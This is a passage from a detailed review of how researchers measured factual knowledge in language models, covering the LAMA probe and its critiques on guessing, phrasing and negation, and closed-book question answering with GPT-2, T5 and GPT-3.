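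LAMA's definition of knowledge does not distinguish between these possibilities, because only the word in the blank counts. One of the paper's findings makes the worry more serious. On T-REx, BERT-large did better when the answer appeared often in its training text, but not when the subject did. If it had learned mainly by reading about each subject, one would expect it to do better on subjects it had read more about.

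Petroni and colleagues also argued that LAMA measures a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, because they had written only one template for each relation and knew that other wordings sometimes worked better. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a model that may fail on "Obama is a ____ by profession" but succeed on "Obama worked as a ____". LAMA used the "by profession" wording, and BERT-large's first guess for Paul Toungui, whom the data lists as a politician, was "lawyer".

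"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" defended using a single template for each relation by comparing it with a knowledge base, which also has only one way to ask for each relation. If the database calls a relation "works-For" and a user asks for "is-working-for", the query returns nothing and scores zero. The comparison is less favourable to language models than it looks, because a database user can look up the correct name of the relation, while there is nowhere to look up which wording will work with BERT.

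Strict marking lowered the scores further. BERT-large answered that an English bulldog is a subclass of "dogs", and scored nothing because the expected word was "dog". It placed the Australian politician Gordon Scholes in the "Labour" party, but the data spells it "Labor". Marking was even harsher on the ConceptNet questions. BERT-large's first choice for what birds have was "wings", which is true, but the expected answer was "feathers".

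These examples support the lower-bound argument, but the argument assumes that right answers come from stored facts. Lucky guesses also raise the score, and enough of them could make it too high. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) summarises later studies that found many guessable answers, as well as models that contradicted themselves when the wording changed. It's safer to treat a LAMA score as a lower bound on how often some suitable prompt would produce the right word.

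The researchers tested how much wording mattered. They took up to 100 facts for each T-REx relation, collected ten Wikipedia sentences for each fact, and replaced the answer in each sentence with a blank. The two BERT models and the larger-corpus ELMo most consistently ranked the right word near the top. These three had trained on the most Wikipedia text, so they may have been completing sentences they had already seen. But the original ELMo, which had not trained on Wikipedia, was not far behind, which suggests that memorized sentences don't fully explain the results. A full Wikipedia sentence also gives a model more clues than a short template does.

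### How the design shaped the scores

LAMA accepts only answers that are a single entry in every model's vocabulary. Petroni and colleagues imposed this rule because producing several words requires extra settings, such as how to compare long answers with short ones, which would have made the results harder to interpret. They excluded two of the five Google-RE relations because of the rule. Kalo and Fichtel point out that words common to several vocabularies tend to be frequent ones. The answers to LAMA's geographical questions are therefore often countries or large, well-known cities, and seldom villages.

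Kalo and Fichtel built their own probe, KAMEL, without this restriction. They tested OPT-13b, a model with 13 billion parameters, and showed it ten worked examples before each question. It scored 52.9% on LAMA's T-REx facts, 24.0% on nearly the same relations in KAMEL, and 17.6% on all 234 of KAMEL's relations. Longer answers explain only part of the drop. Kalo and Fichtel also picked KAMEL's subjects at random, so many are obscure, and some of its questions require a list of answers.

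The candidate list affects the scores too. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *CoLAKE*, repeated the test with a shorter list of about 18,000 candidates. BERT-base scored 11.4% on Google-RE and 32.5% on T-REx, up from 9.8% and 31.1% in the original study. The gain on T-REx is slightly larger than the original gap between BERT-base and BERT-large. A shorter list can't explain some other changes, such as the original ELMo's fall from 4.7% to 0.2% on T-REx. Differences of a point or two between models on LAMA probably don't mean much unless the same group tested both models in the same way.

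Another limitation is that the researchers tested six existing models, which differed in size, training text, internal design and training task all at once. BERT uses the words on both sides of a blank, while Transformer-XL uses only the words before it, so a template such as "Patrick Oboya plays in ____ position" gives BERT an extra clue. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) notes that LAMA scores such left-to-right models only on sentences with the blank at the end. That removes the unfairness, but the models then no longer take quite the same test. Petroni and colleagues stated that they had not compared designs or training tasks. Their study shows that BERT-large got more of these facts right than Transformer-XL did, but not whether its size, training text or training task was responsible.

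### The forecast

At the end of the paper, Petroni and colleagues wrote that language models trained on ever more text "might become a viable alternative to traditional knowledge bases extracted from text". They had inferred from one experiment that extraction might be hard to improve with more data, while language models would keep benefiting from it. They suspected that BERT had an unfair advantage because it had processed more text, so they also gave the extractor the 103 million words of WikiText-103, but its performance did not change significantly.

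The experiment weakly supports the first half of this inference. The extractor already had the sentences that stated the facts, so the extra text could add little, and 103 million words is about 3% of BERT's training text. The paper supports the second half even less. The second version of ELMo was trained on about seven times as much text as the first, now including Wikipedia, and scored 7.1% on T-REx, up from 4.7%. BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base and scored 1.2 points higher on T-REx. Anyone who had extended those trends in 2019 would have predicted slow progress.

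Sun and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on far more text. It scored 24.7% on T-REx, compared with BERT's 32.5%. They suspected that RoBERTa's larger vocabulary lowered its score. If so, LAMA was a poor way to test the forecast made in the paper that introduced it, because a model could score lower even if it had learned more.

The forecast was narrower than many later versions. It concerned databases extracted from text by software, which are much less accurate than those curated by people. It gave no date and no score at which a model would count as viable, so it shares the weakness of the predictions from before 2019. Petroni and colleagues had become more cautious by May 2020, when they thought it unlikely that a model with a fixed number of parameters could reliably store and retrieve the millions of facts in Wikipedia. By then, they were giving BERT a paragraph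 retrieved by a search engine along with each question, which raised its score from 10.5% to 40.8% on Google-RE and from 32.3% to 43.1% on T-REx.

### How the idea spread

The trade site Synced (2019) covered the study in October 2019, before the researchers presented it at a conference in Hong Kong that November. In their survey *Give Me the Facts!*, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) counted 1,416 papers that had cited the study by the end of August 2023, most of which only mentioned it. They removed work that didn't directly examine factual knowledge in language models and added a few papers they had missed, which left 94.

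Those 94 papers used 44 sets of test facts. Many were variations on LAMA, including versions in other languages, versions with the easy questions removed, and medical versions such as BioLAMA and MedLAMA. Developers, including Sun and colleagues, also adopted the original LAMA as a routine test for new models. In 2022, researchers competed to build a knowledge base from a language model's answers, and *Prompting as Probing* (2022) describes one entry.

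The question in the paper's title spread along with the test. AlKhamissi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Review on Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, credit Petroni and colleagues with raising it first and with having "ignited the interest of the community". AlKhamissi's group worked at Meta AI, formerly Facebook's laboratory, but groups elsewhere gave the same account. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) calls the 2019 paper seminal and has nearly the same question as its title. Lecture slides from Stanford (2022) list as a "stretch goal" that language models might "ultimately replace traditional knowledge bases", not only databases extracted from text.

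Youssef and colleagues go further and describe the LAMA study as the first to quantify factual knowledge in such models. But a few months earlier, Logan and colleagues had scored GPT-2 on unfinished factual sentences and concluded that language models could not be relied on for facts. In the LAMA study, Petroni and colleagues asked whether their model might one day replace a database, although it was wrong about two thirds of the time on their largest set of facts.

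## What the probe measured: guessing, phrasing and negation

In November 2019, two months after LAMA appeared, three groups of researchers released replies to it. Two argued that the scores were too high, because BERT could often guess an answer and its answers depended little on some of the words in the question. The third argued that the scores were too low, because BERT had learned facts that LAMA's wording did not bring out. The dispute ran until 2021, and both sides were largely right.

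### Answers that a name gives away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, both French-speaking actors. The paper compares BERT to a quiz contestant who gives the same answers for Marais and Ceccaldi. That contestant would score 50% but probably know nothing about either man.

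To measure how much names helped BERT, the researchers first deleted every fact from LAMA whose answer appears in the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then deleted facts that BERT could guess from a person's first or last name. To test the fact that Jean Marais spoke French, they gave BERT the sentence "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____", and then the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among BERT's top three answers to either, they deleted the fact. They did the same for birthplaces, places of death and nationalities. They called the remaining facts LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

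On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-large scored 30.6% on the original questions, 24.6% after the first step and 23.0% after both. BERT-base fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. For T-REx alone, *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) reports that BERT-base scored 21.8% on the filtered facts, below the 23.8% that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score.

The filter may go too far, since BERT could have learned about Jean Marais from its training text and also be able to recognise a French name. But one comparison suggests that names explain most of the drop. Poerner and colleagues built a version of BERT that replaces the name of a person or thing with a vector learned from Wikipedia, so it doesn't have access to the name's spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. Scores fell much further for models that keep the name, even when their developers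 had added facts from a database. For example, *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* lists a fall from 28.8% to 20.4% on T-REx for CoLAKE.

### Answers that the question supplies

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, suspected that many of the answers came from the prompt (the wording around the subject and the blank). In the T-REx part of LAMA, the five most common answers for each relation cover 48% of its facts on average. Cao and colleagues therefore built a second test, WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations but makes each answer equally frequent within its relation, so the top five cover only 8%.

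BERT-large scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Its answers were nearly as concentrated on WIKI-UNI, where its five most common answers made up 52% of its predictions, compared with 58% on LAMA. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving only "____ was born in ____". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions correlated at above 0.6 with its predictions when the subject was included. The researchers call this "guided guessing" and conclude that models like BERT are not reliable sources of facts.

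That's a fair conclusion for anyone who wants to use BERT as a database. But their figures also contain good evidence that BERT had learned something about individual subjects. Always giving the most common answer would score 22.0% on LAMA and 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT-large beat this by about 8 points on LAMA and by about 15 on WIKI-UNI, so its lower score is actually the more impressive one. (Some of the 15 points may still come from revealing names, which WIKI-UNI was not designed to exclude.)

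*BERT-kNN* (2020) makes the stronger claim that BERT's knowledge is "mainly based on guessing". Its evidence is that BERT could not recall facts that a search component found in Wikipedia, even though BERT had seen Wikipedia during training. This shows that BERT had failed to store or retrieve those facts, but not that its right answers were guesses.

### Birds cannot fly

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) created 42,867 negated sentences by inserting words such as "not" into LAMA's statements. A model that understands "not" should usually change its answer when a statement is negated. BERT-large kept the same top answer for 45% of T-REx facts in relations with one right answer per subject, and for 54% in many-to-many relations. The version of ELMo trained on the larger corpus kept the same top answer for 89% of facts in the first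 group. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 0.61 after "Birds can" and about 0.74 after "Birds cannot".

Kassner and Schütze suspected the cause was a shortage of negated sentences in the training text. To test this, they trained a new BERT on invented sentences, half of them negated, in which anyone who is "good" is also "not bad". The model learned about 90% of the sentences it had seen but completed only about 20% of the unseen ones correctly. When they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it got all of the unseen ones right. So the network could learn negation, but predicting missing words hadn't taught it, even with plenty of examples.

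It's less clear that errors on negated statements count against the idea that a model stores facts. BERT-large completed "Platonism is not named after ____" with "Plato", and it could hardly have done so without learning to associate the two. Negated statements also make poor test questions, because training rewards a model for producing likely text, and people mostly deny things that someone might believe. Kassner and Schütze accept that "The capital of X is not" can sensibly continue with words such as "listed" or "known".

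In their second experiment, they took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front. Given "Talk? Birds can ____", BERT-large now answered "talk". They called such a word a misprime, after "prime", the psychological term for a stimulus that influences a later response. In T-REx relations with one right answer per subject, BERT-large lost 22% of its right answers when the added word was random, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ____". It lost 60% when the word was a wrong answer it had ranked highly, as in "Prussia? Munich is located in ____". On Google-RE birthplaces, it kept only about two of 386 right answers.

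The damage seems to depend partly on formatting. In their 2020 experiments with added passages, Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large a passage about the wrong subject along with each question. Its average score fell by 12.4 points when the passage and question ran together as one text, but by only 0.5 points when BERT's usual separator was between them. BERT's training had also included predicting whether one passage follows another, and it classified only 10–14% of the misleading passages as belonging with the question, compared with about 90% of passages from a search engine. Kassner and Schütze put their misleading words at the start of the statement itself, so their results may exaggerate how easily misleading text changes BERT's answers.

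### Better prompts, higher scores

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had the opposite worry, that LAMA's template could miss a fact BERT had learned from a quite different sentence. BERT's top prediction for "DirectX is developed by ____" was Intel, but for "DirectX is created by ____" it was Microsoft, the correct answer.

For "How Can We Know What Language Models Know?", Jiang et al. collected new prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both halves of a known fact and kept the words that connected them. They also translated prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They then chose among the candidate prompts by testing them on a separate set of about 950 facts per relation, none of which were in LAMA's T-REx set.

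The best single prompts raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% on T-REx and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%, and weighted combinations of prompts reached 39.6% and 43.9%. Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects. Replacing "plays in ____ position" with "plays at ____ position" added 23 points for that relation, and replacing "is affiliated with the ____ religion" with "who converted to ____" added 60 points.

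BERT-large got 56.1% of the facts right when Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as correct if any one of their prompts produced the answer. Nobody could achieve this in practice, because choosing the right prompt for each fact requires knowing the answer. With dozens of attempts per fact, some of the correct answers may also be luck. They also calculated a stricter score that gives every distinct answer equal weight, so that always giving the most common answer scores only 2.2%. On this measure, BERT-large's best gain from the new prompts shrank from 11.6 points to 5.0, which suggests that the prompts helped most with common answers.

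Other researchers automated the search. *AutoPrompt* (2020) describes a program that repeatedly swaps words into a prompt, keeping those that make the right answers to a set of training questions more probable. The resulting prompts often make no sense to a reader. For example, one for country of citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". These prompts raised BERT-base's score to 42.2%. Zhong and colleagues then raised it to 48.6% with OptiPrompt, which, instead of choosing words, directly adjusts the vectors that would normally represent them.

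The search-engine passages that Petroni and colleagues added also raised BERT-large's average, from 30.5% to 42.8%, but the gain mostly reflects reading rather than recall. On T-REx, passages that did not contain the answer turned 3.2% of BERT-large's answers from wrong to right and 3.9% from right to wrong. The overall gain came from passages that did contain it. When Cao and colleagues hid the answer in such passages, scores still rose if BERT could work out the hidden word from the rest of the passage. We can therefore learn little from the passages about whether LAMA had underestimated what BERT stored.

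### Facts from an untrained network

Zhong and colleagues, who developed OptiPrompt, doubted that its 48.6% score meant BERT-base had stored nearly half of the facts. They had adjusted its prompts using up to 1,000 other facts per relation. Learning that Dante was born in Florence should reveal nothing about where John Donne was born, but a prompt can learn to favour common answers, and 72% of the continent facts in LAMA have the answer Antarctica.

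They first trained a simple word-counting classifier, with no language model, on the same facts used to train the prompts. It scored 24.6% on LAMA. It had learned that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, and that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

Then they ran OptiPrompt on an untrained network with BERT-base's design and random parameters. It scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% for the trained BERT-base on the same questions. Most of the successful prompts made the random network produce the most common answer for the relation. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the random network, but it exploited common answers on the trained BERT. Its prompt for "position held" made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Even one of Jiang and colleagues' readable prompts had this problem. Adding "a" to "has the position of ____" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5%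 to 50.9%, when the true share was 27.3%.

Subtracting 19.9% from 50.8% leaves 30.9 percentage points, close to the 30.6% that the hand-written prompts scored on the same questions. The match is probably a coincidence, because BERT may have stored some of the facts that a prompt could also guess, and the word-counting classifier's score suggests that the random network misses some patterns that could be used for guessing.

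Splitting the T-REx facts into two groups gives a more informative comparison. Zhong and colleagues called a fact easy if the word-counting classifier, a partly randomised BERT or a wholly randomised BERT could predict it after training on other facts. The table shows BERT-base's scores in per cent.

| Prompt | Hard facts (23,493) | Easy facts (10,546) | All facts (34,039) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
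| Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's gain of 11 points over the hand-written prompts shrinks to about 2 on the hard facts. OptiPrompt's gain of 17.5 points shrinks to about 9, so it probably did bring out facts the hand-written prompts had missed. Zhong and colleagues warn that some of the hard facts may still be predictable by methods they did not try. The gains were also uneven. For birthplaces, none of the three methods improved on the hand-written prompt's score of 21.1%.

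### The same question in different words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how rephrasing a question affects a model's answers. For their collection, ParaRel, they wrote and collected 328 prompts, about nine for each of 38 relations, and had other people check that the prompts for each relation meant the same thing. To make the task easier, they let models choose only from the possible answers for each relation, such as a list of cities, so the scores are higher than LAMA's.

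With LAMA's original wording, BERT-large got 48.1% of the facts right. It got 65.7% right with at least one wording, but 29.5% with every wording. Two wordings of the same question produced the same answer 61.1% of the time. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large correctly completed "was born in ____" with Amsterdam, but completed "is native to ____" with Madagascar and "is a ____-born person" with Luxembourg.

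Petroni and colleagues had described BERT-large as more robust to phrasing than the other models they tested. Elazar and colleagues' results show that this was little evidence that it would answer consistently across wordings. Consistent answers can also be wrong. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that the paper prints, and a program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but right 23.1% of the time.

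The researchers reduced the problem by giving BERT-base extra training, on just three relations, that rewarded it for giving the same answer to different wordings. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. They also found that BERT was more consistent than RoBERTa, which had trained on more text, and took this as a sign that training bigger models on more data, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, would not always help. But in their results, the larger versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (another successor to BERT) were each more consistent than the smaller version of the same model.

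### One birthplace through the tests

Kassner and Schütze tested BERT-large on the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, a Soviet writer born in Moscow. Given "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____", the model ranked Moscow first with a probability of about 0.30, followed by Kiev with 0.20 and Odessa with 0.08. BERT-large knows this fact by LAMA's definition, which raises the question of when it is reasonable to say that a model knows something.

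These are also the cities one might guess for any Soviet writer called Anatoly. Poerner and colleagues' method would ask BERT in which city "Anatoly" and "Alexine" are common names, and discard the question if it answered Moscow. That would avoid giving credit for a guess, but it wouldn't show whether BERT had guessed. A more direct check would be to ask about other Anatolys, born in Kiev or Odessa. If BERT answers Moscow for all of them, its right answer about Alexine is very weak evidence that it had learned his birthplace. Hiding the name, as Cao and colleagues did, would show whether the prompt alone produces Moscow.

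The next step is to reword the prompt. If BERT also answers "Moscow" to "is native to ____", its original answer is less likely to have been a lucky match with the prompt. If BERT fails on the original wording but succeeds on several others, it has probably stored the fact and failed because of the wording. If only a trained prompt produces "Moscow", researchers also have to check whether the same training could make a network with random weights produce it.

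With "not" added to the sentence, BERT-large still ranked Moscow first, with a probability of about 0.30. Putting "Kiev?" in front of the sentence reduced the probability of Moscow to about 0.002. Neither result shows that the fact is missing, because a model could store Alexine's birthplace and still mishandle the altered sentence. But a database would be unreliable if it changed a writer's birthplace to Kiev because a user had mentioned Kiev.

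The published answers therefore support only the claim that BERT-large associates Alexine's name with a few Soviet cities, most strongly Moscow. It would be fair to say the model knows the birthplace if it answered Moscow for most rewordings of the prompt, gave the right cities for other people with similar names, and did both without a prompt trained on birthplaces. To be usable for looking up the birthplace, it would also have to answer Moscow despite the stray mention of Kiev.

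### Two errors in one score

A little arithmetic shows how a score can be too high and too low for different reasons at once. Let *k* be the share of facts a model has stored, *r* the share of those that the prompt brings out, and *g* the share of all other questions that it guesses correctly. Then

score = *kr* + (1 − *kr*)*g*.

Suppose a model has stored 40% of the facts, the prompt brings out half of them, and the model correctly guesses one in eight of the facts it doesn't recall. It recalls 20% of the facts and guesses another 10%, so it scores 30%. A third of its right answers are guesses, yet the score is still lower than the share of facts it has stored. If another model has stored only 20% of the facts, but recalls all of them and guesses at the same rate, it also scores 30%, which is higher than the share it has stored.

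LAMA-UHN and WIKI-UNI tried to reduce *g*, while the prompt searches tried to increase *r*. Zhong and colleagues' control was needed because training a prompt can also increase *g*. Guessing raises the score and poor prompts lower it, so the two errors can partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. Finding one of these errors therefore did not show whether BERT had stored more or less than its LAMA score suggested. None of this work could start until someone had published a first score, and the same is likely to be true of any ability that developers did not plan. The first people to measure such an ability have no established way to bring it out and don't yet know which shortcuts to rule out.

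### Objections that still apply in 2026

The objections about guessing are mainly about the tests, so they apply to any model tested on questions with many names that hint at the answer or many repeated answers. The findings on phrasing and negation were about the models themselves and might not hold for newer ones.

Phrasing still matters, at least in multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, lowered accuracy by 12–13 points for models with one, three and eight billion parameters. It reports that frontier models are sensitive to phrasing too. Choosing between options is a different task from filling in a blank, so these figures can't be compared directly with Elazar and colleagues'.

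Negation also remains a problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Few people would ever ask the second question, but it is simple, since any other city would be a correct answer. When a model had answered the first question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. On PopQA, a set of purely factual questions, the figures were 45% and 34%. Both companies now have stronger models, which the study did not cover.

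The models in this study repeated an answer more often when they were more confident of it. This supports the view that a model's failure on "not" is weak evidence that it lacks the fact. Yoon and colleagues examined four of the open models internally and found that they handle "not" by weakening the original answer and strengthening an alternative they tend to give, such as Paris. If the original answer is strong enough, the models still give it.

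Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar conflict in six models with public weights. They used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ____" and checked which of two words the model preferred. The models chose correctly for 92–97% of the prompts without "not" but only 45–58% of those with it, where chance would give 50%. Yet in 95–98% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the odds towards the right word, though often not by enough. When the researchers disabled some of the attention components in the later layers, which carry information from one word to another, accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral. These models therefore had some ability to handle "not" that their ordinary answers did not show.

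## Answering questions from memory: GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3

In LAMA, a model had to fill in one missing word in a sentence. The questions people type into search engines are a harder test, because the model has to work out what kind of answer is wanted and then write one of any length. Between February 2019 and May 2020, researchers at OpenAI and Google tested three families of language models on such questions without giving them any text to consult. They tested each family at four or more sizes, so they could see the effect of size when the design and training text stayed the same. LAMA had compared only two sizes of BERT.

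Most of the results come from two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains real search queries, with answers taken from Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA contains questions from quiz websites.

### GPT-2 scores 4.1%

In February 2019, seven months before LAMA appeared, Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They wanted to measure how well a language model could answer questions from memory, which Vinyals and Le had shown only through examples from their subtitle chatbot in 2015. They had trained four versions of GPT-2, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on the same eight million web pages. They did not fine-tune the model on questions, but before each question they gave it some example questions with short answers to show it the style.

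The largest version of GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly by exact match. The smallest did no better than the 1.0% scored by a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question ("who", "where" and so on). The largest got 5.3 times as many right as the smallest, so the smallest scored about 0.8%. Radford and colleagues inferred that model capacity had been "a major factor" in the poor results of earlier neural networks on such questions.

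The four versions differed in little except size, so this comparison is much better evidence about the effect of size than LAMA's, in which most of the six models also differed in design or training text. But all the scores were very low. Systems that searched for documents and then read them were scoring 30 to 50%, and the researchers called GPT-2's performance "much, much, worse". They had also removed Wikipedia from the training text to avoid overlap with other tests, which probably made GPT-2 miss many answers. The questions were hard for people too. Alec Radford tried 100 of them under the same conditions and got 14 right, though according to a footnote he should have got another three.

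GPT-2's probabilities were a good guide to which of its answers to trust. On the 1% of questions where it was most confident, it was right 63.1% of the time. The paper lists its 30 most confident answers on the development set (questions set aside for checking a model during research) and marks 22 of them, or 73%, as right. GPT-2 had given the 30 answers an average probability of 59%, so it was underconfident on these. Several of the wrong answers are near misses of the kind BERT made on LAMA. Asked who appoints the chair of the Federal Reserve, GPT-2 answered Janet Yellen, who had been the chair. Asked who plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones*, it named Peter Dinklage, who plays a different character. It also gave Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

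Anyone reading these results in early 2019 could reasonably have concluded either that language models hold very few facts or that they hold more as they get larger.

### T5 and the closed-book exam

A year later, Roberts and colleagues tested much bigger models at Google. Noam Shazeer, who had co-written Jozefowicz's 2016 study, suggested the test and ran the first experiments on TriviaQA, according to a footnote in the paper. Larger models already did better in those experiments. The paper does not record what score he expected.

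The researchers used T5, which is trained to fill gaps in text. Given "President Franklin ____ born ____ January 1882", it should write "D. Roosevelt was" for the first gap and "in" for the second. T5 can write an answer of any length, whereas BERT predicts a single word or word piece for each position. The researchers fine-tuned T5 to answer questions without giving it any documents. The original T5 had also been trained on some labelled tasks, including reading comprehension, so they repeated the experiment with versions pretrained only on unlabelled text and got almost the same scores.

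The table shows exact-match scores in per cent. The TriviaQA scores are for the development set, and the last row gives the scores of the best retrieval system in the paper's comparison.

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 220 million parameters | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5, 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5, 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5, 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
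| T5, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| Best retrieval system | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

(WebQuestions is a smaller set of search queries whose answers are entries in Freebase.)

Every increase in size raised every score, but by very different amounts. The largest T5, about fifty times the size of the smallest, scored 18.5 points higher on TriviaQA but only 6.7 points higher on Natural Questions. "REALM: Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Pre-Training", which introduced a retrieval system that month, treated the gain on Natural Questions as small for so many added parameters.

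The smallest T5 had a seventh of GPT-2's parameters but scored six times as much on Natural Questions. Size can't explain that gap. T5's training text included many Wikipedia articles, and the model was also trained on tens of thousands of questions from the same collection.

Salient span masking, a method borrowed from REALM, helped most on TriviaQA. The researchers hid a name or date in sentences from Wikipedia and trained T5 for another 100,000 steps to restore it. This added 8.7 points on TriviaQA, more than the 7.2 points gained by going from 3 billion parameters to 11 billion. Training on the same sentences with random stretches of text hidden instead brought no significant improvement. Extra training on whole Wikipedia articles had almost no effect either.

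So T5 improved because it was trained to predict the words that carry facts, and more ordinary training on the same text was not enough. Because ordinary training mostly involves predicting other words, the scores of the plain T5 models understated what networks of that size could learn from text.

Exact-match scoring lowered the scores further. The researchers checked 150 of T5's supposed errors on Natural Questions by hand and found that some were acceptable answers. For example, T5 was marked wrong for naming the actor who plays Red in *Orange Is the New Black* as Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew instead of Kate Mulgrew. After crediting the acceptable answers and dropping the questions that had no definite answer, they estimated T5's real accuracy at 57.8%. They checked only the answers marked wrong, so any lucky matches among those marked right still counted. Retrieval systems would probably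 gain less from the same correction.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged several drawbacks. Their best results needed 11 billion parameters, which made the model too expensive for many users to run. Unlike a retrieval system, which can show the document it used, T5 gives no source, and it produces realistic-looking answers when its confidence is low. Training does not guarantee that a model will learn a particular fact, and there is no direct way to correct or delete one afterwards. The questions also tested trivia and required very little reasoning. The lack of sources and of a direct way to correct facts matters a great deal to anyone who wants to replace a database, and higher scores would not fix either problem.

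### GPT-3 and the effect of examples

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. They trained every version on 300 billion words and word pieces, this time including text from Wikipedia. They did not fine-tune the models on questions. Before each question, a model received only an instruction, one worked example, or up to 64 examples.

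On TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The best T5 result there was lower, at about 61%. GPT-3's score with one example equaled that of RAG, a new retrieval system that could search an index of 21 million documents. With many examples, scores rose without a sudden jump across the eight versions of GPT-3, from smallest to largest: 7.0, 16.3, 26.5, 32.1, 42.3, 51.6, 57.5 and 71.2%. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that models "continue to absorb knowledge" as they grow.

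GPT-3 did worse on Natural Questions, scoring 14.6% zero-shot, 23.0% one-shot and 29.9% few-shot. Its best score was below the 32.6% of the 11-billion-parameter T5 without salient span masking. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers may have been unfamiliar to GPT-3, which would explain why examples helped so much. They also suggest that the questions ask for fine details from Wikipedia that may have exceeded what the model could hold.

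The 64 examples doubled GPT-3's score on Natural Questions compared with an instruction alone. They came from a training set of about 79,000 questions, so they would almost never contain the answer to the question being asked, and they changed none of GPT-3's parameters. GPT-3 must therefore have already held most of the additional answers but failed to produce them in an acceptable form when given only an instruction. A test that used only an instruction would have missed half of what GPT-3 could answer with examples. Jiang and colleagues had found the same problem, on a smaller scale, with LAMA's templates.

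### Questions T5 had already practised

In August 2020, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel showed in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* that many of the test questions were also in the training sets in slightly different words. The results so far may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that a language model with enough parameters can answer a third or more of ordinary factual questions from memory.

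The makers of these collections had divided their questions at random into a training set and a test set. They removed exact duplicates, but people ask search engines the same question in different words, so reworded versions remained. For example, the Natural Questions test set contains "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and the training set contains the same question with "does" instead of "plays". To find such pairs, Lewis and colleagues took 1,000 test questions from each collection and had experts compare each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. The experts found a match for 32.5% of the Natural Questions sample, 33.6% of TriviaQA and 27.5% of WebQuestions. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only a word or two.

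They then scored several systems separately on questions repeated from the training set, new questions whose answers appeared there, and new questions with new answers. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions, in per cent. Fusion-in-Decoder is a retrieval system that reads 100 documents per question, and BART is a smaller model that, like T5, writes out its answers. The last row is a program that finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer.

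| System | All | Repeated question | New question, known answer | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion, with salient span masking | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

(This T5 had trained on about 10% more questions than the training set contains, which may be why it scores a little higher here than in the earlier table.)

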